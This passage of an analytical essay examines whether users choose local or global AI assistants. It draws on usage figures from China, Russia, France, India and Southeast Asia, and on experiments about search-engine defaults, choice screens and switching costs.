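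Many Indians objected online to Sarvam offering Chinese AI models. Sarvam had been the best-known advocate of Indian independence in AI, and the IndiaAI Mission had given it subsidized computing for that purpose. In a Bloomberg interview carried in Business Standard's *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026), co-founder Pratyush Kumar replied that "we haven't changed our motto". He said building models is expensive and selling tokens helps pay for it. Vivek Raghavan, the other founder, said private money had paid for all the chips behind the service.

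Rediff's *Sarvam AI Co-Founder Counters Social Media Scrutiny On Token Factory* (2026) reports that Kumar later added that the subsidy had gone towards training the 105B model, and that the government had paid it to the chip suppliers, not to Sarvam. The government also denied that anyone had misused its support, according to the Hindi newspaper *Amar Ujala*. The accusation that public money paid for Chinese AI therefore looks weak, though critics can still ask why the company the government picked to build Indian models needs to sell Chinese ones.

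Sarvam said it was already processing more than 450 billion tokens a day on a Chinese model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Sarvam AI's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017* lists a price of 14 rupees per million input tokens. At that rate, 450 billion tokens would bring in about 6.3 million rupees a day, or 230 crore (2.3 billion) rupees a year, while Sarvam's total revenue in the last financial year was 45.1 crore. The real income could be much higher or lower, because output costs about four times as much as input, and input stored from an earlier request costs less than a fiftieth of the standard input price.

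Most of this work probably has little to do with Indian culture. Sarvam recommends the model for analysing long documents and for agents that carry out tasks in many steps. On its page for the previous version, *DeepSeek V4 Flash*, Sarvam warned that the model was "not tuned for Indian languages". A developer in Bengaluru who wants a program to check contracts in English may not care about that. So DeepSeek's popularity among Sarvam's customers doesn't show that Indians prefer a Chinese model's answers about weddings or parents.

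Raghavan defends the service mainly as a way to keep data in India. He argues that when Indians use a model on foreign servers, they pay for the tokens and then "double-pay" with their data. Running DeepSeek in India addresses both this problem and the risk that a foreign supplier cuts off access, so Raghavan's two arguments for Indian AI, about data and dependence, do not require an Indian model. However, it does not improve group representation, because the model keeps its Chinese defaults.

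In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan blame the government more than Sarvam for the company's decision to sell Chinese models. They accept that Sarvam must answer for the public support it received, but argue that its decision is a consequence of India backing a few chosen companies without building the industry around them.

### What people are choosing when they choose local AI

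Neither country yet has a good example of a general chatbot that runs on a domestic model and that many consumers use. Localized products have done better. Millions of Koreans have used Wrtn, and KakaoTalk has made a version of ChatGPT available to nearly everyone there. People seem to want an assistant that gets Korean slang right, books a table or phones the electricity company. An American model can do all of this if someone connects it to the right services.

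This success is limited evidence about which values users want an assistant to have. If a Wrtn user asks whether to leave a job that her parents are proud of, the persona will answer in warm, idiomatic Korean, but unless Wrtn's instructions cover family duty, the advice will probably reflect the preferences of OpenAI's raters. Supporters of group representation can't cite her use of Wrtn as a choice of Korean values, and supporters of user preference can't cite it as a rejection of them, because she has never seen what a model trained on Korean judgments would say.

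Sarvam's callers, by contrast, get a localized model without having chosen it, and its defaults may affect far more people than the Indus app has. If Sarvam trains its models to follow "users", it will have to decide whether that means the insurer SBI Life or SBI Life's customers. The insurer might prefer an agent that ends calls quickly, while a widow making a claim might prefer one that lets her explain.

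To learn whether people want a localized model, a company would have to change the model and keep the rest of the product the same. SK Telecom's switch from A. to A.ll won't test this, because the functions will change along with the model. Wrtn could run such a test fairly easily, since its system already sends different requests to different models and could send some to a Korean one. Token Factory already gives developers a choice between models, including Sarvam 105B and DeepSeek. If Sarvam published how many tokens each model processed, by language and type of task, the figures would show whether developers pick the Indian model for work in Tamil or Marathi.

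## Who uses local assistants in China, Russia, Europe and Southeast Asia

South Koreans and Indians can choose between local assistants and ChatGPT, and most choose ChatGPT. In China and Russia, local assistants are far ahead. But OpenAI doesn't officially offer ChatGPT in either country, and the most popular assistant in each belongs to a company whose other apps people already used every day. So local assistants could be ahead because ChatGPT is not officially available, because people already used the company's other apps, or because people like the local assistant more.

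ChatGPT is available in France, where the best-known local models come from a startup, and in most of Southeast Asia, where they come from a state-backed research programme. Comparing countries can't fully separate the effect of ChatGPT being unavailable from the effect of a strong local platform, because the two tend to occur together. Comparing assistants within one country helps more, since only some of them are backed by a platform.

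### Doubao, Qwen and DeepSeek in China

ByteDance's Doubao had 382 million monthly users in the first half of 2026, compared with 167 million for Alibaba's Qwen and 130 million for DeepSeek. These are estimates from the research firm QuestMobile, reported in 凤凰网科技's *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜* (2026).

They can't reveal whether Doubao's users would rather have ChatGPT. But people in China do choose among several capable domestic assistants, and the results of that competition are informative. QuestMobile also measured how often people opened each app in September 2026, as the business newspaper 每日经济新闻 reported in *AI入口大战接近尾声？* (2026). Multiplying the two sets of figures gives a rough idea of total use:

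| Assistant | Monthly app users, first half of 2026 | Uses per user, September 2026 | Total uses a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 382 million | 72.0 | About 27.5 billion |
| Qwen | 167 million | Under 20 | Under 3.3 billion |
| DeepSeek | 130 million | 65.9 | About 8.6 billion |

Qwen has more users than DeepSeek but gets less than half as much use. The user counts are a few months older than the usage frequencies, but the gap is much too large to be explained by that. DeepSeek's users spent 137 minutes a month on it, slightly more than the 133 minutes Doubao's users spent on Doubao. Between June and September, DeepSeek's uses per person rose by 5.8% while Doubao's fell by 6.1%.

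Many of Qwen's users arrived during a giveaway at Chinese New Year, when the big AI companies competed for new users with cash gifts, advertising and rewards for inviting friends. *AI App半年考* (杜 and 罗, 2026) cites estimates from another data firm, Xsignal, that Qwen grew from 72 million monthly users in January to 322 million in February. After the campaign it fell to between 170 and 190 million, so more than half of the people it had gained soon left. By June it was back above 200 million, nearly three times its January level. The giveaway seems to have brought in many people who stayed but don't use Qwen much.

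Xsignal estimates that Doubao had 528 million users in June, far more than QuestMobile does. Xsignal includes Doubao's website as well as its app, and may double-count people who use both. But its figure for Doubao alone exceeds QuestMobile's estimate for all of China's standalone AI apps together, which was 499 million users that month (杨, 2026, *QuestMobile2026 中国移动互联网半年报告*). Both firms put Doubao first by a wide margin, but it would be unwise to rely on either figure for anything more precise.

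The AI apps that phone makers supply have an even larger audience, 755 million. These usually come with the phone, so many of their users never chose them.

A big platform helps an assistant find users, but it hasn't put Tencent's Yuanbao ahead of DeepSeek. Tencent owns WeChat, which 1.15 billion people use every month. Even so, by Xsignal's count, Yuanbao lost users two months in a row and had fallen below 100 million by June. DeepSeek has more users than Yuanbao, though it has no messaging app, shop or video service to direct people to it. DeepSeek's users opened it an average of 66 times in September, compared with 39 times for Yuanbao's users.

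DeepSeek is therefore the best evidence from China that people will seek out a local assistant because they like it, though it isn't evidence that they prefer it to ChatGPT.

### Twenty interviews in Shanghai

The interview study in which 17 of 20 Chinese users strongly preferred domestic tools comes closer to that comparison, because many of the interviewees had used both domestic and foreign ones. Chen Qu and Wilfred Yang Wang, who describe the study in Melbourne Asia Review, held the interviews in Shanghai between January and March 2025. They recruited participants through community contacts and an open online call. All 20 were regular AI users, including office workers, students and small business owners.

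Qu and Wang recruited their 20 participants through an open call in one of China's richest cities, and these people may differ from other Chinese AI users in ways that no formula can correct for. If the 20 had been picked at random, the result would fit a true share anywhere from about 62% to 97%, which would at least suggest a majority. The interviews also took place when pride in Chinese AI was probably at a peak, because DeepSeek's R1 model had drawn worldwide attention after its release in January 2025.

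The interviews are better evidence about people's reasons, which were rarely technical. An office worker in Pudong said that she could defend her rights as a citizen if a Chinese company leaked her data, but wouldn't know whom to call if it leaked in the United States. A teacher said that preparing lessons with Doubao felt like "supporting our own team".

Some people preferred different assistants for different questions. One graduate student used DeepSeek to keep her information in China, but complained about her university to ChatGPT so that the Chinese government wouldn't find out. A lawyer said a Chinese assistant gave him stock answers that mentioned no real flaws when he asked about the government's shortcomings, while ChatGPT gave several specific criticisms. Another student called Chinese AI "closer to our culture" but said it sometimes seemed to hide things or give official answers.

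These remarks complicate the case for group representation. The graduate student wanted an assistant that understood Chinese culture without repeating the government's position, but a national model may not offer one without the other. In Kymlicka's terms, cultural understanding protects the group, while repeating the government's position restricts its members. A supporter of individual choice could add that the student already switches frames herself, opening one app for work and another for complaints. App statistics would count her as a DeepSeek user but wouldn't show why she also keeps ChatGPT.

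Twenty interviews are enough to establish that such reasons exist and that one person can hold several of them. Measuring how common each reason is would require asking a large random sample the same questions, and in China some people might not answer the one about the government honestly.

### Alisa AI and its rivals in Russia

Alisa AI, from the Russian search company Yandex, reached 59 million people in September 2026, according to data from the research firm Mediascope in rb.ru's *Аудитория нейросетей в России выросла вдвое* (2026). That is 48% of people in Russia over 12. DeepSeek reached 11%, and GigaChat, from the bank Sber, reached 5%, according to Sostav.ru's *Аудитория нейросетей в России выросла более чем в два раза* (2026).

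ChatGPT isn't among Mediascope's top three, probably because of how Russians reach it. OpenAI doesn't officially serve Russia, so people have to connect through a VPN, which makes them appear to be in another country, or use a messaging-app bot that passes their questions on. Mediascope counts only the assistants' own websites and mobile apps, so it leaves out the bots.

Geoboost, a company that tracks how brands appear in AI answers, tried to correct for this. It combined surveys, Mediascope's panel, web traffic and the companies' own reports, and added an allowance for channels that the panel doesn't cover. Its estimates of weekly users, from Sostav.ru's *Почти 50 млн россиян еженедельно пользуются нейросетями* (2026), put ChatGPT second:

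| Assistant | Mediascope: share of people over 12, monthly | Geoboost: weekly users |
|---|---|---|
| Alisa AI | 48% | 30.9 million |
| ChatGPT | Not in the top three | 8.2 million |
| DeepSeek | 11% | 6.1 million |
| GigaChat | 5% | 5.7 million |

The two columns conflict. Eight million weekly ChatGPT users would be almost 7% of Russians over 12. ChatGPT's monthly share would be at least that high, so it should have ranked above GigaChat on Mediascope's list. Either Mediascope misses many ChatGPT users or geoboost allowed for too many. The first seems more likely, given what Mediascope leaves out, but geoboost's estimate relies on so many adjustments that it could easily be wrong by a few million.

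Alisa AI's lead is too large for such errors to reverse, but it is less clear how much of it reflects users' preference. Nikita Khudov, who runs geoboost, says Yandex created the lead by putting the chat into its search engine and browser. Yandex had already gained share in search after the rules on default apps changed, so the assistant started with a large audience. Alisa had also been the voice of Yandex's smart speakers for years before it became a chatbot, which made the name familiar in many homes.

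These channels can push user counts up or down. Someone who clicks on the chat while searching for train times becomes an Alisa AI user without having looked for an assistant. But Mediascope doesn't count people who only read AI answers above their search results, and a count based on website and mobile app use also misses people who only use the assistant through a speaker. The newspaper Ведомости, in *Еженедельное число пользователей «Алисы AI» достигло 41 млн человек* (2026), gives 41 million weekly users for early September, about a third more than geoboost's estimate. Different rules about whom to include may explain the gap.

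Russians also use Alisa AI lightly. Geoboost estimates that its weekly users turn to it 5.3 times a week on average, while ChatGPT users worldwide send an average of 25 messages a week. If ChatGPT's 8.2 million Russian users matched that worldwide average, they would send about 205 million messages a week, more than the roughly 164 million requests Alisa AI gets from nearly four times as many users.

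That calculation could easily be wrong. Russians who need a VPN may write to ChatGPT less often than Germans or Brazilians do, and if they send fewer than 20 messages a week, Alisa AI comes out ahead. With Ведомости's higher user count, the two would be about level. But people who put up with a VPN to reach a chatbot are presumably keen on it. People also used Alisa AI five times as often in the first week of September as they had a year earlier.

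Surveys find more interest in foreign assistants than Alisa AI's lead would suggest. ComNews' *70% россиян используют бесплатные ИИ-решения* (2026) reports on a survey by an industry alliance and MTS AdTech, the advertising business of a Russian phone company. In that survey, 30% of respondents used both Russian and foreign free services, 23% used only Russian ones and 17% used only foreign ones. The other 30% had paid for a service at some point. Among people who used only free services, nearly as many used a foreign assistant (47% of all respondents) as a Russian one (53%).

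This kind of survey counts someone who opens DeepSeek once a month the same as someone who uses Alisa AI every day, but it does show that a large share of Russian AI users have tried alternatives. Foreign assistants are even more popular among people active on social media. The analytics company Brand Analytics ranked Alisa AI third among them for March to May 2026, behind ChatGPT and Claude, as Ведомости reported in *«Алиса AI» вошла в топ‑3 самых популярных нейросетей в России* (2026). People who post about AI are probably keener on technology than average and more willing to get around a block.

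GigaChat has the same two advantages as Alisa AI. ChatGPT is restricted in Russia, and GigaChat's developer, Sber, is the country's largest bank, with an app that tens of millions of people use. Yet GigaChat's monthly reach is about a tenth of Alisa AI's and less than half of DeepSeek's. The kind of platform may matter more than its size, because people already use search engines to ask general questions, while few open a banking app for that.

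DeepSeek ranks second on Mediascope's list, although it has no Russian platform and doesn't claim to represent Russian values. Russians can open it without a VPN, and when ChatGPT is hard to reach, some people turn to another foreign assistant that is easier to access.

### Mistral's assistant in France

Within Europe, local and global assistants compete most directly in France. Mistral, the country's leading AI company, offers a free assistant that works well in French, and anyone in France can also use ChatGPT. Mistral renamed its assistant from Le Chat to Vibe in 2026 (Paquette and Rees, 2026, *Mistral AI boucle le rachat d’une start-up spécialisée dans la pub*).

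In September 2025, ChatGPT had 21.6 million unique visitors in France, about 14 times as many as Le Chat's 1.5 million. Médiamétrie's *Young people at the forefront of the conversational AI revolution* also reports 2.8 million for Google's Gemini, with Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot just behind Le Chat.

The *Baromètre du numérique* (2026), from the French telecoms regulator Arcep, also shows ChatGPT in the lead. It covers 4,145 people interviewed in June 2025. ChatGPT was the most-used AI for 63% and Gemini for 13%. All other assistants, including Mistral's, shared the remaining 24%. Gemini does better here than in Médiamétrie's count, perhaps for the same reason that the South Korean trackers disagreed about it.

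In France, 51% of users told Arcep that they used more than one generative AI service, so loyalty to a single app can't fully explain why so few people use Mistral's. Some people may not know it exists, and others may have tried it and found it less useful. France runs a public site where people compare models without seeing their names, which is a better way than a survey to test whether people find Mistral's less useful.

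In February 2025, just after the French company Mistral released a phone app for its assistant, Le Chat, President Emmanuel Macron urged viewers in a television interview to download it instead of ChatGPT. Seven months later, Le Chat still had about one visitor for every 14 who went to ChatGPT.

French people who support European technology may be sincere even if they don't use it. A person may want France to have its own AI company for the same reason she wants it to have an army, without wanting to use the company's assistant herself. Her switching to Mistral would also do almost nothing to keep it in business, and she would have to use an assistant she likes less. The same problem arises with shared cultural harms, which one person's choice of assistant does little to prevent.

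Mistral's future doesn't depend only on French consumers. Médiamétrie's review of the year, *Audiences and Results Internet*, notes that in 2025 Mistral became France's first "decacorn", a startup worth more than 10 billion. An assistant with 1.5 million visitors, most of whom presumably don't pay, can't explain that valuation. Investors are betting mainly on sales to companies and governments, which these audience counts don't include.

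ChatGPT was still far ahead of Le Chat in both French measurements, which came after the American tariffs of April 2025. The disputes between Europe and the United States should have given people a new reason to switch, but counts made only after the tariffs can't show whether they did, because Le Chat might have had even fewer users before. Both counts also came well before the Anthropic shutdown of June 2026, which was a much more direct warning to anyone who relied on American AI.

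A proper test would compare monthly visitors to Mistral's assistant in the spring and late summer of 2026, with Gemini's growth as a baseline to account for the expanding market. In 2025, 28.1 million people in France used a chatbot each month, and the number of daily users grew almost 3.5-fold in a year, so Mistral could double its audience and still lose share. The name change also complicates surveys, because some people who use Vibe may say they use Le Chat.

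### SEA-LION and Sahabat-AI in Southeast Asia

People mostly use Southeast Asia's best-known local models through other organizations' services. AI Singapore publishes SEA-LION for developers to download and build on. A typical service built on it helps migrant workers in Thailand with cross-border law, and probably few of its users have heard of SEA-LION.

Sahabat-AI is closer to a consumer product. Two large Indonesian companies launched it in November 2024: the phone company Indosat and GoTo, which runs the ride-hailing app Gojek and the payments app GoPay. They released the model for other developers to use, added it to GoPay, and in 2025 launched a public chat service. Indonesians can therefore choose Sahabat-AI as an assistant or come across it in GoPay.

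SEA-LION and Sahabat-AI are both built on foreign models. AI Singapore has built later versions of SEA-LION on Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and, from late 2025, Alibaba's Qwen. Indosat and GoTo made Sahabat-AI by further training versions of SEA-LION in Indonesian and in regional languages such as Javanese and Sundanese. When someone in Yogyakarta asks Sahabat-AI about a wedding, the answer may draw on training by an American company, by AI Singapore for the region and by the Indonesian developers for Java.

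Neither model has an audience figure comparable to those for Doubao or Alisa AI. Download counts are a particularly poor substitute, because a developer who downloads SEA-LION once may use it to serve a million people or none. GoPay's customer count would also be a poor substitute, since most customers open the app to pay for something.

*U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026) gives the closest measure of the competition, comparing website traffic to American and Chinese assistants from 135 countries. After DeepSeek's release in January 2025, the Chinese share of visits rose from 3% to 13% in two months. Chinese assistants had lost most of that gain by August, when American assistants had about 93% of visits. The Chinese share had passed 20% in only 11 countries, and was highest in developing countries and those with close ties to China. Website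 traffic misses people who use only phone apps, who are common in Southeast Asia, but American assistants almost certainly lead in most of the region.

Chinese models cost between a sixth and a quarter as much as their American rivals. Wang and Siler-Evans point out that ordinary users rarely notice the price difference because they use free versions. Developers do notice it, and they can also download and adapt many Chinese models. Chinese companies may therefore reach more Southeast Asians through regional models like SEA-LION than through their own apps. This prospect is uncomfortable for supporters of group representation, because a regional model built on Qwen could replace some American defaults with Chinese ones.

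### The missing rival and the local platform

Comparisons within countries suggest that a platform helps but is not decisive. DeepSeek became one of China's most heavily used assistants without one. Yuanbao and GigaChat have struggled even though their owners run some of the most popular apps in their countries. Doubao and Alisa AI have done best. Both are backed by large companies, and Alisa AI also has a place in the search box.

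ChatGPT's absence seems to matter more than the strength of local companies' platforms. In South Korea, India and France, the countries with usable figures where ChatGPT is officially available, no local chatbot comes close to it in usage. South Korea is the strongest evidence because its companies do own strong platforms.

But these are only five countries, and China and Russia differ from the other three in more than the absence of ChatGPT. Both have large internet companies that grew with limited competition from American ones, and both have governments that restrict what an assistant may say. If OpenAI began serving Russia, many people might stay with Alisa AI out of habit or because it is already in their browser, while others might switch immediately. Some Russians already use ChatGPT through a VPN, which is evidence that others would switch, but these users are the people most likely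 to want it.

Supporters of group representation therefore can't treat Doubao's 382 million users as people who chose Chinese values over American ones. Supporters of user preference have a problem too, because people in China and Russia haven't been free to choose the global assistants.

| Setting | Is ChatGPT officially available? | Does the local developer own an established platform? | Who leads |
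|---|---|---|---|
| China | No | ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent do; DeepSeek doesn't | Doubao, with 382 million monthly app users |
| Russia | No | Yes: Yandex has search, a browser and speakers, and Sber has a bank | Alisa AI, with 59 million monthly users |
| France | Yes | No | ChatGPT, with 21.6 million monthly visitors in September 2025 |
| Southeast Asia | Yes, in most countries | Indosat and GoTo do; AI Singapore doesn't | American assistants, almost certainly |

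## Why people stay with the dominant assistant

In South Korea, India and France, people can use a local assistant, but most use ChatGPT. A person may keep using it for several reasons. It may be better than its rivals, or she may wrongly believe that it is. She may never think about switching, or she may lose something if she does, such as two years of saved conversations. Rivals may also be unable to reach her through the phone plan and apps she already has. Supporters of user preference take ChatGPT's wide use as a sign that people like it more, but any of these reasons could explain it.

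The first case is the only one in which her staying is good evidence of what she would choose after trying the alternatives. Usage figures look the same in all five cases, so researchers need experiments that remove one obstacle at a time and count how many users switch. Economists have done this for web search, where Google holds about 90% of the world market even though users can reach a rival with one click.

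### Paying Google users to try Bing

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, had 2,354 desktop users in the United States install a browser extension that recorded their searches. The results come from the 1,461 people who met the researchers' criteria and kept the extension for two months. Of these, 96% mainly used Google. The researchers randomly assigned the Google users to different offers, all involving Microsoft's search engine, Bing:

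| What the researchers did | Who accepted | Who used Bing afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Asked people to choose a default search engine and helped them set it | No offer to accept | 1.2% chose Bing |
| Paid $10 for using Bing for two weeks, then asked people to choose | 58% | 33% of those who had switched |
| Paid $10 for making Bing the default for two days, then left people alone | 81% | 60% of those who accepted after two weeks, 46% after two months |

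Almost no Google users switched to Bing when they had to choose between the two, which suggests that few had wanted Bing but never got round to changing. Yet a third of the people who were paid to use Bing for two weeks kept it when they faced the same choice after the payments ended. The main difference between the two groups was that the second had tried Bing.

### Better, or only believed to be better

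Google's quality explains much of its lead. Two thirds of the people who tried Bing for two weeks chose to go back. Some wouldn't try it at all. When the researchers offered $25 to use Bing for two weeks, about a quarter of the group's searches still went to Google. But many others hardly cared which search engine they used, since a payment of just $1 raised Bing's share to 31%.

Mistaken beliefs explain part of the lead too. Before the trial, the people who took the $10 offer rated Google well above Bing. Afterwards the gap in their ratings had shrunk by more than a third. When the researchers asked people why they had kept Bing, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it. (They could give more than one reason.)

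Allcott and colleagues also secretly made Bing worse for some people by having the extension reverse the order of the results on each page, so that the best ones came last. This wiped out the improvement in people's ratings of how relevant Bing's links were, so Google users had expected ordinary Bing to be about as bad as the version with reversed results.

The sabotage had less effect on what people did. It lowered Bing's later share by an estimated 3.4 percentage points, though the true effect could be anywhere from zero to about 9 points. That should worry a local AI company that plans to win users by improving its model. People who have never opened its app won't notice the improvement, and even those who notice may not switch.

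The 57% who had got used to Bing raise a problem for the idea of informed preference. If using anything for two weeks makes people like it more, a trial changes their preferences as well as revealing them. The experiment's few Bing users offer a partial check. Google's share of their searches rose to 18% when the researchers simply asked them to choose a default, and was 16% after a paid two-week trial of Google. So trying Google didn't make them like it more, though it should have if use alone were enough. But there were only 65 of these people, and most had probably used Google before.

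### People who never reconsider

The group that made Bing its default for two days is the most relevant to governments that want a national assistant on every phone. Two months later, nearly half of those who had accepted the offer were still using Bing. Of the people who kept it, 38% said they wanted to, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or that switching was too much effort.

From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that 34% of users (plausible range 20% to 41%) are permanently inattentive, meaning they never reconsider their default. The cost of changing the setting was less than one cent when spread over each two-week period. The researchers could distinguish inattention from switching costs because a person who wants to switch but finds it a hassle should do so when someone walks her through the steps, and hardly any Google users switched when given that help.

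Most inattentive Google users would choose Google if someone asked them, so inattention alone doesn't explain why Google is so far ahead. These users stay both because they don't think about switching and because they prefer Google, and either reason is enough to keep them. In the researchers' model of the American desktop market, making everyone attentive barely changes Google's share, correcting everyone's beliefs lowers it by 9 percentage points, and doing both lowers it by 13.

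### A thousand users and a local assistant

The same reasoning applies to a local assistant. Suppose that 1,000 people start with a global assistant, and that 400 of them would prefer the local one if they tried both. Only 50 of those 400 expect to prefer it. Suppose also that 34% of people are inattentive, as in the search experiment, whatever their tastes, and that switching costs nothing. The number who switch without any prompting is then

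(1 − 0.34) × 50 = 33.

In the model, a choice screen makes everyone pay attention, so all 50 switch. If everyone has to choose after trying both assistants, up to 400 switch. If the local assistant becomes the default, the model predicts that 604 people stay with it, including all 340 inattentive people and the 264 attentive people (40%) who like it more.

| Situation | People using the local assistant | People using the assistant they like less |
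|---|---|---|
| Global default, no prompt | 33 | 367 |
| Choice screen, no trial | 50 | 350 |
| Global default, everyone has tried both, no prompt | 264 | 136 |
| Local default, no prompt | 604 | 204 |
| Everyone tries both, then chooses | 400 | 0 |

Every row has the same 1,000 people with the same tastes, but the local assistant's share ranges from 3% to 60%. A minister who believes that many citizens would like a local assistant could therefore be right even if its share is 3%, or wrong even if its share is 60% after the government has put it on every phone.

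The choice screen doesn't measure how many people would prefer the local assistant after trying it. If only 50 people would, the first two rows would still be 33 and 50. A government that saw 5% of people pick the national assistant on a choice screen couldn't tell whether 5% or 40% would like it after trying it.

I made up the 400 and the 50 for illustration, and the 400 is a maximum. In the search experiment, 42% of Google users turned down $10 to try Bing. A government would likewise find it hard to get everyone to try a new chatbot seriously.

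### What the remedies would cost

Allcott and colleagues used their model to predict how several remedies would change the American desktop market. They also estimated the benefit or harm to users in dollars, based on how much money it took to get people to switch.

| Remedy | Change in Google's share | Effect on the average user, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Choice screen in Google's browser, Chrome | −1.3 points | +$0.07 |
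| Bing as the default in every browser | −39 points | −$73 |
| Bing as the default for two weeks, then a choice screen | −15 points | +$0.06 |
| Google shares its search and click data with Bing | No change | +$0.01 |

Making Bing the default would hurt people who strongly prefer Google but never change the setting. The estimated loss of $73 depends on how strong that preference is. The researchers capped anyone's preference at $25 per two weeks, and with a cap of $50 the loss rises to $110.

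A delayed choice screen, which people see only after two weeks with Bing, avoids nearly all of this harm because everyone eventually has to choose. A government that wants to give a national assistant a fair chance could follow this model by installing the assistant on new phones and asking owners a few weeks later which one to keep. But the average benefit to users is close to zero, so the case for a delayed screen rests mainly on the value of more competition. The researchers also admit that it would be hard to carry out.

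A choice screen can even hurt the smaller company. Bing gets many of its users from Microsoft's Edge browser, where it is the default, and some of them would leave if they had to choose a search engine. Hovenkamp (2024) argues on theoretical grounds in *The Competitive Effects of Search Engine Defaults* that defaults covering a small part of the market can encourage new competitors, while a dominant company's broad defaults usually harm consumers. On this view, a regulator could reasonably let a Korean phone maker preinstall a Korean assistant while stopping Google from buying the default position on every phone.

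Microsoft and Google both have an interest in these results. Three of the five researchers previously worked at Microsoft Research, and another has been a litigation consultant for Google. The experiment covered only desktop computers, and its participants were younger and better educated than the average American.

*Competition by Design* (Kandula, Cohney and Mayer, 2026) describes an experiment that extends this work to iPhones. Some participants see a choice screen that includes Google, some see one without it, and others get DuckDuckGo as their default search engine. The researchers ask participants about quality before and after. If people rate Google's rivals higher after using them, part of Google's reputation comes from people's inexperience with the alternatives.

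### Yandex at home and abroad

Governments have tried some of these remedies on phones. *Competition and Defaults in Online Search* (Decarolis, Li and Paternollo, 2025) estimates that after regulators limited Google's control over defaults, its share of searches fell by less than 1 percentage point in Europe but by more than 10 points in both Russia and Turkey.

The three remedies were quite different, as Decarolis and colleagues explained in a 2023 version of the paper. In Russia, all Android users got a choice screen offering Google, Yandex and Mail.ru. In Europe, people saw a choice screen only when they set up a new Android phone, so most phones in use were unaffected. In Turkey, the competition authority acted on a complaint from Yandex and made Google change its contracts so that phone makers could pick another default, but users got no choice screen.

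Huawei, one of the largest phone makers in Turkey, then made Yandex its default search engine in 2020, and Google lost more than 10 points. Both search engines are foreign, so loyalty to a national company can't explain the change. This is good evidence that defaults alone can move a lot of people. A foreign assistant could presumably gain as a national one would from a deal with a phone maker.

Loyalty might still have mattered in Russia, where people had to choose Yandex themselves. But Yandex was also a familiar and capable search engine there, and the market data don't show who chose it because it was Russian and who chose it because they knew it was good. Decarolis and colleagues found that well-known local search engines gained the most from choice screens, but most of Europe had no such search engine.

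Listing more rivals didn't help much in Europe. At first, search engines had to win an auction for a place on the European choice screen. From September 2021 places were free, and Google's largest rival in each country became more likely to appear. Decarolis and colleagues report in the paper's online appendix that this didn't reduce Google's share. A company that gets its users from another company's default can also lose them when the contract ends. For example, they note that Huawei later replaced Yandex with its own search engine, Petal Search.

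In Russia, a choice screen helped a strong local company that people already knew, which is encouraging for supporters of group representation. But a little-known national chatbot would be in the position of Europe's smaller search engines, whose results were discouraging.

### Are chatbots like search engines?

Inattention probably matters less for chatbots than for search engines. People who type a question into a browser's address bar get the default search engine without thinking about it, but most ChatGPT users have to open ChatGPT. Google builds Gemini into Android phones, yet ChatGPT leads Gemini in South Korea, India and France. Preinstallation can't be the main reason for ChatGPT's lead, though it could become important as phone makers build assistants into more phone functions. Bhargava, Kramer and Wipusinawan (2025) expect preset defaults to spread to chatbots.

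Many keen users have also tried several assistants. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed 388 people in late 2025. Of the 170 who gave complete answers about the assistants they used, 82% had used at least two in the past six months and 53% at least three. Most people who had moved to another main assistant had left ChatGPT, including 11 of the 14 who moved to Claude and 18 of the 21 who moved to Gemini. ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek got average ratings between 3.78 and 3.80 out of 5.

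The participants came mainly from Reddit groups and professional networks interested in technology, so they very likely knew about ChatGPT's rivals. In the French regulator's much broader survey, about half of AI users used more than one service. However, a person can know Gemini or Claude without knowing whether she would like a local assistant.

The survey also suggests that people's first assistant shapes their opinions. ChatGPT users who had started with it rated it 4.16 out of 5, while those who had switched from another assistant rated it 2.82. Awan and colleagues think people get attached to the first assistant they use. This is plausible, but some of the gap could arise because people who started with ChatGPT and disliked it had stopped using it and so didn't rate it. A randomized trial like the one with Bing would settle the matter, because the researchers would decide which assistant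 each person tried.

The release of DeepSeek's R1 model was the nearest thing to a worldwide trial. Chinese assistants' share of website visits jumped afterward and then fell back. Wang and Siler-Evans found that this share was higher in 2025 than in 2024 in every country they studied. Many people evidently tried DeepSeek and left, but in August 2025 Chinese assistants still got more than three times as many visits as they had just before the release.

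So ignorance and habit don't stop people from trying a new assistant that is getting worldwide attention. DeepSeek had both a much better model and enormous free publicity, and it is impossible to say how much each contributed. Most local assistants have had neither. Wang and Siler-Evans found that assistants from countries other than the United States and China together got 0.15% of website visits.

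Wang and Siler-Evans conclude that American assistants probably lead because they came first and work better. They reached this view mainly by ruling out price, the number of supported languages, and government diplomacy as explanations. For diplomacy, they counted embassy announcements about cooperation on AI. China's announcements targeted far more countries than America's, with little apparent effect on which chatbot people opened. They didn't test quality directly, and they say that what drives people's choices remains an open question.

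### What an assistant remembers

Switching from Google to Bing is very easy, partly because users lose so little by leaving Google. A chatbot may have stored a person's job, her children's names, her health problems and the way she likes her emails written, which she could lose by switching. How easily people switched in the search experiment is therefore a poor guide to chatbots with memory.

Suppose a local assistant would save someone five minutes a week, but she would need three hours to explain all this again. She would need 36 weeks to recover that time. If she expects another assistant to be better than both within six months, she is right not to switch, even though she thinks the local one is better. Her staying would then be a misleading sign of which assistant she prefers.

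Awan and colleagues conclude that switching costs between chatbots are negligible. But they measured how many assistants people use, not how hard it is to give one up. A person can use Claude for an afternoon and still keep her old conversations in ChatGPT. Memory that lasts across conversations was the second most wanted feature among participants, with 19 of 159 answers. If companies provide it, users will get a better assistant that is harder to leave.

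Using two assistants avoids some of the loss. The graduate student in Shanghai who used DeepSeek for work and ChatGPT for complaints didn't need to share information between them. But someone who wants help planning a week around both her job and her mother's care needs one assistant that has information about both.

Memory could also make a cultural frame harder to move to another assistant. A user who has typed "assume a Tamil family" into a settings box can copy the phrase into a rival app, but she may not know what to copy if ChatGPT has learned from hundreds of conversations how her family does things. Supporters of individual choice therefore have a reason to want companies to let people export what an assistant has learned, in a form that they can read and other assistants can use.

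### When no assistant speaks the language well

People should have the strongest reason to leave a global assistant when it is bad at their language. The simplest measure, the number of languages a developer says its assistant supports, predicts success poorly. In July 2025 Wang and Siler-Evans counted 119 languages for Alibaba's Qwen3, 111 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 102 for DeepSeek R1, but between 50 and 75 for ChatGPT, which had far more users than any of the other three.

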